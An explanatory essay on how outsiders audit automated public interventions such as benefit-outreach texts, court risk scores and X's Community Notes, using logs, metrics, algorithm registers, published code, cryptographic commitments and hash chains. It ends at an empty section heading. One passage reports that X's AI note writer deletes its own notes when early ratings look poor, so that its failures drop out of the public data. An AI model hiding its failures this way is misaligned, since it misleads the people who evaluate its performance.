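# Auditing AI-Driven Public Interventions Through Logs, Metrics and Public Records

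## Automated public interventions and the records they leave

Public bodies and large online platforms use automated systems to decide whom to contact, what to offer, what to show and whom to investigate. A tax office scores returns for signs of fraud, a housing department ranks applicants by need, and a social network picks which posts appear first in a user's feed. Each of these is a public intervention, meaning an action by which a public body or a platform tries to change what many people know, receive or do. The operator is the body that runs the intervention and is responsible for it. An affected person is anyone whom the intervention selects, contacts, scores or passes over. People who are passed over may never learn that the system exists.

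Such systems are common, and they range from mild to severe. At the mild end, the organisation mRelief texted 194,402 phone numbers in Maryland belonging to families who received a summer food benefit for children but not SNAP, the main American food-assistance programme (Route Fifty, *Text campaigns can help states increase public benefit participation*, 2026). At the severe end, over 60 per cent of Americans live in places where courts consult a risk score before deciding whether to hold a defendant until trial (Liu, Raji and colleagues, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025). To check what either kind of system did, people outside the operator have to work from the records it leaves.

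### How hard an intervention presses

A text message about food assistance and a night in jail require different amounts of evidence, so it helps to rank interventions roughly from least to most severe.

1. Information: the operator publishes or shows something, and people may ignore it.
2. Reminder: the operator picks out a person and sends a message about a step that person could take.
3. Offer of help: a caseworker rings and proposes to fill in the form together.
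4. Default enrolment: the operator signs the person up, and staying out takes an effort.
5. Priority or eligibility ranking: a score settles who gets a scarce thing first, or at all, and a person who declines the assessment usually goes without.
6. Investigation: a flag sends an official to look into someone's affairs, with or without that person's agreement.
7. Sanction: the operator stops a payment, imposes a fine or locks someone up.

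The order adapts the "intervention ladder" of Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which appears in *Nuffield Council response to consultation on mandating calorie labelling*. It runs from doing nothing, through information, help and changed defaults, to incentives, disincentives and finally the removal of choice. Each higher rung needs a stronger justification. The Council wrote the ladder for public health, and it has no rung for ranking or investigation, which make up much of what automated systems do in government.

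Byskov (2019), in *Qualitative and quantitative interpretations of the least restrictive means*, objects that the ladder counts how many options people keep but neglects which freedoms they lose. A fine for missing a health check ranks lower on the ladder than an outright restriction, yet it may leave a poor family no real choice but to attend. *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) disputes the assumption that people are freest when the state leaves them alone, and proposes a two-sided ladder on which an intervention can also add to autonomy. A reminder about unclaimed money might do so. *Snakes and ladders* rejects the ladder altogether as a model for policy decisions.

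These are good objections to a ladder that ranks what a government may do. They matter less if the ladder is used only to ask how hard an intervention is to refuse. Any claim that an intervention is non-coercive depends on the answer, since non-coercive roughly means that people can refuse without penalty, threat or loss of what they were due. Byskov's point about money still applies, because a text from the office that pays someone's rent may put more pressure on them than the same text from a charity.

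The software also does not determine an intervention's place in the order. Liu and colleagues describe courts that use the same prediction, that a defendant will fail to appear, both to decide on detention and to recommend supervised release. In Cook County, supervised release consists of electronic monitoring, while a pilot in Queens provided counsellors and social services. An outsider needs a record of what the operator did with the score to know how coercive the system is.

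### Why a prediction in use is an intervention

Liu and colleagues argue that putting a risk score to use amounts to a change of policy, even though the score looks like a measurement that leaves its object unchanged. They write X for what the institution knows about a person, D for its decision and Y for the outcome. Under the most common rule, the institution estimates the risk R(X) and acts when R(X) > t. The budget often determines the threshold t. For example, an agency with money for 10,000 letters sets t so that 10,000 people score above it.

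Choosing people by their risk without the intervention ignores how much the intervention would help them. Let Y(1) be the outcome for a person if the agency acts and Y(0) the outcome if it does not. The rule considers only Y(0), but the benefit of acting is Y(1) − Y(0). The person least likely to claim a benefit may also be someone who would not claim it even after receiving a letter. There can be sound reasons to serve the neediest first anyway, but that is a value judgment by the operator, and the model's accuracy does not show whether it was right.

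Data-driven interventions have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points, and an observational study of Wisconsin's dropout warnings that suggested weak effects or none. In an experiment with a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers, caseworkers largely ignored it. An auditor who had only the tool's scores, and no record of what the caseworkers did next, could not tell that the intervention had hardly taken place.

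Predictions can also change what they predict, which researchers call performative prediction. People may change their behavior in response to the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a family that buys books after learning that the number of books at home is used to forecast a child's success at school. The prediction may also affect the outcome directly. In an example from *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), a bank's view of a client's creditworthiness determines the interest rate, which then affects the client's finances. If the higher rate pushes the client into default, the bank's forecast proves correct. Accurate predictions can therefore still do harm, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) point out in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

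The formal version is short. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises once the model is in use (this D is not the decision above). *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) defines performative risk as the model's expected loss on that new distribution:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

An error rate measured on data from before deployment can differ from PR(θ), which reflects the conditions that deployment produced. This difference becomes a bigger problem when the operator retrains the model. Suppose a model predicts who will fail to claim a benefit, the operator texts those people, and some of them claim. The next year's training data then show similar people claiming, so the retrained model may score them as likely to claim, and the operator won't text them. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites a related finding that when people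 rely too much on a model's predictions and the model later trains on the resulting data, its false positive rate rises. Unless the operator records both the score and the action that followed, nobody can later separate what the model predicted from what the action changed.

### Four kinds of evidence from one text message

In an invented example, a council pays a heating grant that many entitled households never claim. It scores 40,000 households on how likely they are to be entitled but not to have claimed, then texts one adult in each of the 10,000 that score above 0.70. The phone network confirms delivery of 8,800 texts. Of the people who received them, 264 reply STOP and 440 claim the grant within sixty days.

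Automated public interventions produce four kinds of evidence. A log records individual events as they happen, such as a score, a message, a refusal or an override (when staff depart from what the system proposed). A metric is a number computed from many events. Published criteria are the public rules, inputs and thresholds the system uses to select people or actions. A register entry describes the programme, using set fields, in an algorithm register, which is a public list of the automated systems a government or city uses.

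| Evidence | In the heating-grant programme | What a reader can learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log row | 2 March 2026, 10:14:07; person 04417; score 0.82; rule version 3; text B; delivered 10:14:11; no override | What the system did about this person, and when | Whether she was entitled; whether other events are missing |
| Metric | Claims within 60 days ÷ texts delivered = 440 ÷ 8,800 = 5.0% | How often a claim followed a text | How many would have claimed anyway |
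| Published criterion | Text one adult per household if the score exceeds 0.70, no claim is on file and nobody there has replied STOP | Whom the council intends to text | Whether the system kept to the rule; why 0.70 |
| Register entry | Heating grant reminder; scores households and sends texts; owner: Head of Benefits; contact: team mailbox | That the system exists, its purpose and who answers for it | What happened to any particular person |

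The log row is the most exact of these records and the narrowest. It shows that a text reached a phone, but not that anyone read or trusted it. In a pilot in which twelve Welsh councils used data to find people who were missing out on benefits, some recipients were unsure whether the letters were genuine, according to the Welsh Government's *Review of the Local Authority Data-Led Benefit Take-Up Pilot in Wales* (2026). The row alone also doesn't show whether someone edited it later, a problem that tamper-evident logging addresses.

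The first thing to check about the metric is its denominator. The 440 claims are 5.0 per cent of the 8,800 texts delivered, but 4.4 per cent of the 10,000 sent. Real campaigns involve the same choice. Route Fifty reports 170,707 successful deliveries for the Maryland campaign. It also reports that 55 per cent of targeted households completed an eligibility questionnaire, and that more than 40 per cent of those were found "likely eligible". That is a little over a fifth of the households targeted, and being likely eligible does not mean a household received food assistance.

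Showing that a campaign caused new claims is harder. The Welsh councils reported that about 15 per cent of the households they targeted went on to receive an award, and a typical campaign targeted 100 to 250 households. Yet official figures on Pension Credit, a top-up for poorer pensioners and the benefit that most councils targeted first, showed no obvious difference in trend between councils inside and outside the pilot. The evaluators found the two results compatible, since some twenty awards per campaign would barely show in the totals. They are right, but the 15 per cent figure still doesn't show how many of those people would have claimed without a letter. Field experiments in California provide evidence on this, and *Interventions to Bolster Benefits Take-Up* puts the gain from light-touch outreach at between 0.14 and 2 percentage points. Among 8,800 people, that would be between 12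 and 176 extra claims, far fewer than the 440 a council might announce.

A published criterion may not show how its thresholds were chosen. The table that turns scores into recommendations for the Public Safety Assessment, a score that American courts use before trial, circulates widely, but Liu and colleagues note that it is unclear how anyone arrived at the thresholds. An outsider needs both the published rule and the log to apply the rule to every household the council scored and count the cases where the system did something else.

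Register entries are meant to be brief. Britain's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) specifies a plain summary for the general public, with a couple of sentences per question, and a second tier of detail for journalists, civil society groups and other informed readers, which includes the role of the senior person responsible. Most teams that already have the information need three to five hours to write an entry. According to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, the standard is mandatory for government departments and for arm's-length bodies that serve or deal directly with the public. It remains a recommendation for the wider public sector, which includes councils like the invented one.

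### Auditability, and who may read what

A system is auditable if someone outside it can check stated claims about it against evidence. *AuditMAI* (2024) defines auditability more practically, as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant material for answering concrete questions. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from transparency and explainability, which people often confuse with it. Transparency is the availability of information about a system. A council that publishes its criterion but deletes its log is fairly transparent but barely auditable. If it keeps a full log but opens it only to an inspector, it is fairly auditable but barely transparent. Explainability means that people can understand how the system reaches its results. The council could send every household a clear reason for its score, but that wouldn't help an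 outsider check whether the texts went to the households selected by the rule.

A system can be auditable for years without anyone auditing it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats an audit as a hypothesis test. In the heating grant example, suppose the council claims that fewer than 1 per cent of its texts went to people who had already replied STOP. An auditor draws 300 texts at random from the log and checks each against the recipient's earlier replies. If the true share were 1 per cent or more, the chance of finding no violations would be less than 5 per cent, so a clean sample is reasonable support for the claim, provided the log is complete. The paper also favours black-box access, where the auditor feeds inputs to a model and observes the outputs without seeing inside. The auditor could then test whether two households that differ only in postcode get the same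 score, but would miss the unwanted texts because they come from the sending system, not the model.

The public can have the register entry, the criteria and the metrics, but it should not have the log, because a neighbour could learn from it who is poor. An appointed auditor needs the log, but a copy alone is not enough. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) holds that accountability requires someone outside the organisation who is entitled to ask specific questions and receive truthful answers. Another body, such as a court, may hold the power to punish an operator that refuses to answer or lies. In that case the public controls the operator indirectly, through its laws and auditors, without reading the files. The paper examined 16 guidelines on AI in the public sector and found little awareness that public disclosure and auditing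 rest on different entitlements.

The affected person's main interest is in the log row about her and the rule that produced it. She also needs someone to be accountable for both. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* warns that this accountability can be a formality, for example when a person can question the official who used the software but not the managers who insisted on it or the company that built it.

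People who agree on all these definitions still disagree about which records to demand and how far to trust them. Some would publish as much as possible, including registers, criteria and code. Others focus on logs that outsiders can verify without trusting the operator. A third group prioritizes the right to contest a decision, since a record is of little use to someone who cannot get the decision changed. A fourth distrusts auditing itself, because a clean audit can make a system look more respectable than it deserves. These groups disagree about whether records can show the absence of coercion, how complete the records are, whether metrics remain reliable once they become targets, and whether affected people can use the records.

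## The case for publishing registers, criteria and code

Publishing how an intervention works is the most direct way to let outsiders check it. Officials who score, rank or text people use a power that belongs to the public, so they owe the public an account of it, whether a clerk or a program applies the rule. Haataja, van de Fliert and Rautio (2020) argue in *Public AI Registers* that because people in a democracy can already ask for the grounds of an official decision and contest it, they should be able to do the same when a government automates the decision.

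Publication also brings in more readers than any inspectorate could employ, and they know different things from inspectors. In the heating grant example, an inspector who compared the log with the council's published rule would find that the system had followed it. A lodger in a shared house who read only the rule might see that the rule itself is bad, because if one housemate replies STOP, the reminders end for everyone at the address.

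Some of the benefit of publishing a rule comes before anyone reads it, because the operator must first write the rule down and imagine how a hostile reporter would read it. For example, if council staff had thought of setting a lower threshold in wards with close elections, they would probably drop the idea rather than publish it.

### The publicity condition

This last argument has a long history in political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines people choosing the principles of justice for their own society. They must assume that everyone will know these principles. Rawls calls this requirement the publicity condition and traces it to Kant. It rules out any principle that works only while people are unaware of it.

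In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein turned the condition into a rule that a government should not adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its own citizens. Officials who break this rule risk embarrassment if the policy comes to light. They also disrespect people by treating them as objects to be steered. Thaler and Sunstein partly have default enrolment in mind, and think a government that enrols people automatically should be open about this and its reasons.

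Thaler and Sunstein's version of the publicity principle is weaker than Rawls's. Rawls assumes that people actually know the principles of justice, while Thaler and Sunstein ask only whether officials could defend a policy if they had to. Officials tend to judge this leniently, and a duty to publish corrects for that by letting other people judge whether the policy is defensible.

Publicity does not stop every bad rule. A rule that singles out an unpopular minority for fraud checks may embarrass nobody and might even win votes. Publicity can also work against reasonable rules, because people can game criteria they have read, though this is a more serious worry for fraud checks than for a heating grant.

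### What registers ask for

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public AI registers in September 2020. Haataja and colleagues, who worked on the registers, believed no government had opened one before. Each entry uses the same headings to describe one system, in language that a reader without technical training should be able to follow. The table below lists the headings, with invented answers for the heating grant.

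| Heading | Some of what it asks | What the council might write |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | What is the goal, whom does the system affect, and how does it work in outline? | Finds households that probably qualify for the grant and texts them |
| Accountability | Which department is responsible, how can people reach it, and which suppliers took part? | Head of Benefits; team mailbox; a software firm built the score |
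| Datasets | Which data does the system learn from and use, and where do they come from? | Council tax and housing benefit files |
| Data processing | What kind of model is it, and how does the operator measure its performance? | A regression model; share of texted households that turn out to qualify |
| Non-discrimination | What would unfair bias mean here, and how does the operator test for it? | Compares scores by age and disability once a year |
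| Human oversight | Where can staff intervene, and what training do they need? | Staff answer every reply within five working days |
| Risks | Which risks did the operator find, and how did it weigh them against the benefits? | Some texts will reach people who do not qualify |
| Explainability | If the effects on people are serious, what reasons led to a given outcome? | Score reasons on request |

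The question about risks and benefits is the hardest to answer well. A council would have to explain why it set the threshold at 0.70, when a lower one would reach more entitled households but also bother more households that are not entitled.

All the answers are the operator's own descriptions, and a reader cannot recalculate anything from them, but people can hold the operator to them. If the council writes that staff answer every reply within five working days, a household that waited three weeks can prove that wrong. Haataja and colleagues would also publish the source code where possible, or at least open it to independent auditors. They expect disputes over intellectual property and suggest that cities settle these in new supplier contracts. They acknowledge that a register does not by itself fix a biased system.

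Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard follows a similar pattern, with a short public summary and a second tier for better-informed readers. The European Union goes further by making registration a legal duty. Its AI Act of 2024 sets up a public database of high-risk systems, including software for deciding who gets public benefits. The company that supplies such a system must enter its intended purpose, the data it uses and a brief account of its logic. A public authority must then register its own use of the system and summarise its assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and data protection. This second entry is useful because the same software can do different things in different offices. But entries on policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that the public cannot read, which hides some of the most coercive uses. The EU has also postponed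 the duties for high-risk systems.

*Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena, 2024), a survey for the international initiative Global Partnership on AI, found 83 repositories of public algorithms. National bodies published 49 of them and regional or local bodies 17. The rest came from supranational bodies, universities, civil society and private organisations. Of the 75 active repositories, 37 were American and 14 Dutch. The American lead is due in large part to an executive order of December 2020 that required each federal agency to list its AI uses, except classified and sensitive ones.

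The most common fields were the system's name (69 repositories), its purpose or a description of what it does (68) and the unit in charge (52). Only nine repositories named the outside developer. Britain's records were among the four fullest, with 37 fields per system. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena also worked from a list of things a government could disclose, and found no examples in any repository of eleven of them, including how far the system achieved its objectives, whom it had helped or harmed, and whether officials revoked decisions made with it. Outsiders would most want these facts about an intervention, but from a typical register they learn what a system is for and whom to ask about it, and almost nothing about its results.

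Registers also cost money to maintain. Colombia's public dashboard went offline in May 2023 because the government had not renewed a software licence. Nine repositories existed only as PDF files, which make it awkward to compare hundreds of systems. Overlapping registers cause confusion too. Amsterdam's own register listed four systems when the Dutch national register listed 41 for the city.

### Getting the rule and the code

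Few register entries contain the rule the system applies. A 2016 French law requires certain public bodies to publish the rules behind their main algorithmic processes when individual decisions are based on them. Elsewhere, people have had to ask for this information. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena describe a teacher in Catalonia who requested the source code of the program that picked members of university entrance exam boards. The Catalan government's technology centre refused, but in 2017 the region's access-to-information commission ordered it to hand over the code. The commission reasoned that candidates for the boards had an interest in verifying that the program treated them equally.

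When public bodies refuse to disclose code, they usually cite security. El Salvador's information institute barred public access to 49 health ministry systems for seven years after a citizen asked for their code. In Spain, the non-profit Civio requested the code of BOSCO, a program that decides whether vulnerable customers get a discount on their electricity. A court rejected the request in April 2024, citing the risk to other people's information, but the Supreme Court overturned that decision in September 2025.

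Code alone may not answer the main question, which is how a program treated people. When the Spanish government released the code of its Covid contact-tracing app in 2020, some of the researchers who had called for openness said it was only a first step. Code shows how a program would treat a given input, but a reader also needs the inputs it received, and governments can seldom publish those.

### A platform that publishes nearly everything

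The fullest working example is Community Notes, which the social media company X launched in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still called Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. If raters who usually disagree with each other find a note helpful, X displays it under the post for everyone. X publishes the notes, the ratings, the history of each note's status and the code that turns ratings into decisions.

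Community Notes is a private platform's system, and it is at the mild end of the range of interventions from information to sanction. It adds a note that readers may ignore, while the post stays up and its author keeps the account. It is also easier to make open than a benefits office's system would be, because contributors rate under pseudonyms and the posts are already public.

Publishing the data and algorithm influenced the design of Community Notes. Jay Baxter, who helped build the system, told Asterisk in *The Making of Community Notes* that this openness meant the team could not naively add up votes. Anyone could have read such a rule and organised a group to win under it. X therefore needed a rule that would still work when its opponents knew it, which is close to what the publicity condition requires.

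### How the scoring model finds agreement

The model predicts how each rater u will rate each note n:

predicted rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

Here μ is the mean of all ratings. The rater intercept i(u) is high for people who rate generously, and the note intercept i(n) is high for notes that people like regardless of their viewpoint. The rater factor f(u) places a person on a scale of viewpoints, and the note factor f(n) measures which end of that scale the note appeals to. A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The software fits all the intercepts and factors together so that the predicted ratings are close to the real ones. It infers the viewpoint scale from who agrees with whom, without labels for who is on the left or the right.

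A high note intercept means agreement across camps because the last term, which contains the note factor, can only account for ratings that divide by camp. When one camp likes a note and the other dislikes it, a large note factor explains both reactions. If both camps like the note, raising the factor would raise the predicted rating for one camp and lower it for the other, so only a higher intercept can raise both. The software also penalises large intercepts more than large factors, so a note gets a high intercept only when viewpoint cannot explain its ratings.

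For example, suppose the mean is 0.17 and two raters have intercepts of 0 and factors of +1 and −1. Note A has an intercept of 0.45 and a factor of 0.1, so its predicted ratings are 0.17 + 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.72 and 0.17 + 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.52. Note B has an intercept of 0.10 and a factor of 0.6, so its predicted ratings are 0.87 and −0.33. The formula is linear, so it can produce values below 0 even though no real rating is negative. The last column of the table assumes that nine in ten raters come from the first rater's camp.

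| | Note intercept | Rater at +1 | Rater at −1 | Average with nine in ten raters at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Note B | 0.10 | 0.87 | −0.33 | 0.75 |

A simple count of opinion would rank Note B higher because it has the better average, but the model ranks Note A higher, regardless of the size of the larger camp.

X displays a note when its intercept rises above 0.40, so Note A would qualify and Note B would not. A displayed note can then fall to 0.39 and stay displayed (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, with figures to June 2026). X runs several versions of the model, and a core version with three main variants determines the outcome in about nine in ten cases. In practice, X's own team reports, a note also needs at least ten ratings (Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), *Community-Driven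 API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). A note's status locks two weeks after the note is created, under a policy that *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) dates to January 2023.

The published rule measures agreement between camps rather than truth, so a false note that both camps believed would score higher than a true note that one camp resented.

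### What outsiders have learned

Because X publishes both the ratings and the code, outsiders can repeat its decisions instead of reading a description of them. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues recalculated the notes' scores with X's unmodified code and found an oddity just below the threshold. Of the notes with a final score between 0.39 and 0.40, 77.9 per cent had been displayed at some point, compared with under half of those between 0.35 and 0.38. They traced the jump to the 0.39 tolerance in X's documentation. The finding is small, but no register entry would have let outsiders see this pattern in the decisions and match it to a published rule.

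They also tested whether having a note displayed keeps volunteers writing. They compared people whose first note finished just above the display threshold with people whose first note finished just below it, because the two groups should be similar. Display seemed to raise the chance of writing a second note by 9.6 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −3.3 to 23.5, so there may be no effect. They also found that the most active 1 per cent of authors had written 36 per cent of all helpful notes since 2024.

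Most Community Notes never reach the public. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) covers 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024, of which X displayed 43,782, or 10.0 per cent. Of the displayed notes, 30.2 per cent later disappeared when their status changed. For notes written between January 2024 and June 2026, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 9.4 per cent had a final status of helpful and 87.1 per cent were still waiting for more ratings. Unlike the 10.0 per cent figure, the 9.4 per cent figure excludes notes that X displayed and later removed, so the share never shown since 2024 is likely to be somewhat below 90.6 per cent.

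Notes often remain undecided because too few people have rated them, rather than because raters rejected them. Miller and colleagues found that 54 per cent of the undecided notes from June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings, which is effectively too few for a note to be displayed, however good it is.

Other researchers have used the data to study accuracy and effects. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite an assessment in which medical professionals judged 97 per cent of 205 notes about Covid-19 accurate. Miller and colleagues cite Slaughter and others (2025), who found that reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared. Research from 2026, however, suggests that raters avoid claims that take effort to check, and that the system may moderate polarising posts too little. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) combines official data up to December 2025 with X's consensus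 code to study the influence of a very active minority.

Outside criticism may also have led X to change Community Notes. In *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), analysts told the Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, that their study was possible only because X had opened its data. They also credited public complaints about slow notes with prompting X to pilot a new scoring method in November 2025. That is their interpretation of X's motives, but advocates of publication hope for this sort of change.

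### The arrival of AI writers

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (June 2025) proposed letting language models write notes while only people rated them. X admitted the first AI writers that September. An early count by the Tow Center, which Columbia Journalism Review reported, found that eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10 per cent of the notes visible each day. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) puts AI writers' share of all notes, displayed or not, at 7.4 per cent for September 2025 to March 2026.

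Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 per cent of all visible notes on X in the first three weeks of May 2026. It described the accounts as anonymous and wrote of "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". In September, Miller and colleagues reported that X's own AI system, the Community Writer, runs through several accounts, and that in June it wrote 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of displayed ones. Outsiders could count the AI notes from the public data, but the data did not show that X was the largest author.

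X has since released the Community Writer's code, including its prompts and a list of the accounts it has used. Miller and colleagues say that it uses the same public interface and has the same quotas as any other AI writer, and that human raters still decide which notes appear. They report that the number of notes qualifying for display each day rose by 86 per cent after AI writers were introduced. These claims come from the operator, but outsiders can check some of them against the published ratings.

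Studies comparing AI and human notes have reached different results. R Street found that 18.0 per cent of AI notes reached display, more than double the human rate. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI writer and found that human notes reached display more often, but that fewer of the AI's notes ended up rated unhelpful (1.12 per cent against 4.13). They warn that their writer posted later than people did and so collected fewer ratings, which the algorithm penalises. Some of the AI advantage in R Street's comparison could come from the choice of posts, because AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already questioned, while people can write about anything.

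AI-written notes will become harder to count. Since February 2026, a contributor's request for a note can also prompt an AI to draft one, which people then rate and improve (Engadget, *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, 2026). Miller and colleagues exclude these collaborative notes from their figures.

### What the public data leave out

Deleted notes are the most troublesome gap. X removes them from its public data, so *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cautions that its four-year dataset shows the archive as it stood on one day in April 2025, not the full history. This matters more now because the Community Writer deletes its own notes when early ratings suggest they will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. An outsider who calculates its success rate from the remaining notes will miss many of the failures. Miller and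 colleagues count deletions as low-quality outcomes in their evaluation, which they can do because they have X's records.

Contributors also appear in the data under pseudonyms, which protect volunteers from harassment but also hide organised interests. Indicator revealed that the most active contributor was tied to Web3 Antivirus, a security start-up that used an automated process to post notes about cryptocurrency scams. The methods of independent AI writers are also hidden, even from X, unless the developers publish them.

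Openness also depends on money and skill, because anyone may download the files but few people can rerun the system. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues needed high-performance computers to recalculate final scores, and they lacked the resources to reconstruct each note's score at every moment.

The files also do not show whether a note is right. Renée DiResta built an AI writer to correct election rumours and approves each draft herself. She reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that an accurate, neutrally worded correction may still fail to persuade raters.

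The files also do not show which false posts nobody corrected. NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, collected posts with false claims about the 2026 midterm elections and found no note on 93.1 per cent of them, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*. Thirteen posts had a note, which implies a sample of about 188. NewsGuard had to find the false posts itself because X's notes and ratings alone are not enough to calculate that percentage.

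## The case for logs that outsiders can verify

When a note on X is deleted, it also disappears from the data that X publishes. Any operator that publishes its own account of a system can similarly decide what the account contains and change it later. In the heating grant example, nobody outside the council can tell from a register entry whether it describes the system that sent the texts. Another group of writers, many of them computer scientists, therefore wants operators to create, at the time of each decision, evidence that they could not have produced later. Much of this evidence can stay secret, as long as outsiders can check it.

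Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) gave the best-known statement of this position in *Accountable Algorithms*. They doubt that publishing source code would resolve much. Few people can read code, and even experts often misjudge what a program will do. If a model learned its rule from data, the code shows only how the model learned. Some rules, such as a tax office's tests for fraud, may have to stay secret. Even someone who has read the whole rule may still wonder whether the rule or an official with a grudge singled her out for an audit.

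They ask for something more modest, which they call procedural regularity. The operator must decide every case under the same announced rules and must have recorded those rules before knowing whom they would affect. Otherwise, a corrupt tax office could look up a person's circumstances and then write a rule to catch her. Anyone with the rules and the inputs must be able to reproduce each decision. If the process involves chance, no interested party may control the random choices.

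### Sealing the rule in advance

The basic tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters, or fingerprint. The slightest change to the file gives a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. The council could commit to its scoring model like this:

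1. It saves the model and the selection rule in a file m and picks a long random number k as the key.
2. It calculates the fingerprint c = H(m, k), where H is the hash function.
3. It prints c in a newspaper in January, before it scores anyone.
4. If a court asks for the rule in June, the council hands over m and k. The court recalculates the fingerprint and compares it with the newspaper.

Readers can't learn anything about the rule from the fingerprint, because k is random and secret. If the fingerprint were computed without k, anyone who knew the rest of the file could try every threshold from 0.01 to 1.00 and see which one produced c.

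A commitment does not stop the council from lying. It could seal a page of nonsense, or falsely claim to have lost the key. The court would then know that something was wrong, but not what. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the court could assume the missing file was unfavorable to the council, as American courts may do when a party destroys evidence.

A sealed rule also does not show that the council used it. To prove that, Kroll and colleagues use zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a common illustration, a man wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, differ in colour, without telling her which is which. She hides them behind her back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she did. If the balls were identical, he could only guess, and his chance of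 being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince her that the balls differ, but she still does not know which is red.

Software can do something similar for a calculation, and can record the whole exchange in a file that anyone can check later. For each household, the council would publish three commitments: A to the rule, B to the household's data and C to the decision. It would also publish a proof that applying the rule in A to the data in B gives the decision in C. A neighbour who downloaded the file would not learn who is poor or who received a text, but he could check that every proof refers to the same A, which means the council used one rule for everyone. If a household appealed, a court could order the council to reveal what the commitments contain.

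The same technique can establish some facts about the rule itself, for instance that a credit score would not have changed if the applicant's gender had been different. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can be inefficient for some applications. They also insist that designers build these methods in from the start, because the methods cannot fix a badly designed system later.

### A lottery that nobody can check

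Kroll and colleagues apply these tools to the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the US State Department grants 50,000 permanent resident visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants. The department groups applicants into six regions, orders each group at random and selects from the top. In the 2012 lottery, it announced incorrect results because of programming errors and lax management. Some applicants also suspect that the department favours its friends. That suspicion is dangerous for winners, who may face reprisals at home from people who take a visa as proof of secret work for the Americans.

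Publishing the program would not dispel the suspicion. The program takes its random numbers from the operating system, so a second run would pick different winners. Nobody could therefore confirm the result of the first run. An official could also run the program thousands of times and keep the result he liked. Publishing the list of applicants might help an auditor, but many applicants do not want anyone to know they applied.

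In the redesign, every random choice follows from a single starting number, called a seed, which the department does not control. The seed might come from a public draw or from numbers that several independent organisations supply. Well before the draw, the department commits to its software and the applications it received. Afterwards it publishes a zero-knowledge proof that this software, run on these applications with this seed, produces the announced winners.

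Kroll and colleagues mention one remaining weakness only in a footnote. The department could add applications from people who do not exist and, if one of them won, give the visa to someone of its choosing. The proof would still hold, since the program treated the invented applicants exactly as it treated the real ones. Proving that nobody added an entry is hard, and Kroll and colleagues point to research on secure electronic voting for methods. For logs, missing entries are a worse problem than invented ones.

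### What a hash chain protects

A hash chain makes a log hard to rewrite. Each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so every fingerprint depends on the whole history up to that point. The three entries below are invented examples from the council's log, with fingerprints cut to four characters.

| Entry | Event | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March, 10:14: text sent to person 04417 | none | 7c1e |
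| 2 | 2 March, 18:40: person 04417 replies STOP | 7c1e | b04a |
| 3 | 9 March, 10:15: second text sent to person 04417 | b04a | 39d8 |

The third entry is embarrassing for the council, because its rule forbids texting anyone who has replied STOP. If a staff member changes the reply in the second entry to "Thanks", that entry's fingerprint will no longer match b04a, the value stored in the third entry, and anyone who recalculates the chain will notice.

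A more careful forger would also recalculate the second and third fingerprints, and the new chain would look valid. To prevent this, the council has to give the latest fingerprint to someone else at regular intervals. If an auditor has held 39d8 since 9 March, no rewritten log will produce it. Without this checkpoint, a chain protects a log against outsiders and careless staff, but not against the operator.

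Suppose instead that the STOP reply never entered the log because the software that receives replies was down that evening. The log then has two entries, both texts, and the second carries the fingerprint of the first. The chain is intact and matches any checkpoint that an auditor holds, but the log contains no sign that the council broke its rule. A log can therefore have integrity, in that nobody has altered its entries, and still be incomplete, in that a relevant event is missing.

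### Claims that an auditor can settle

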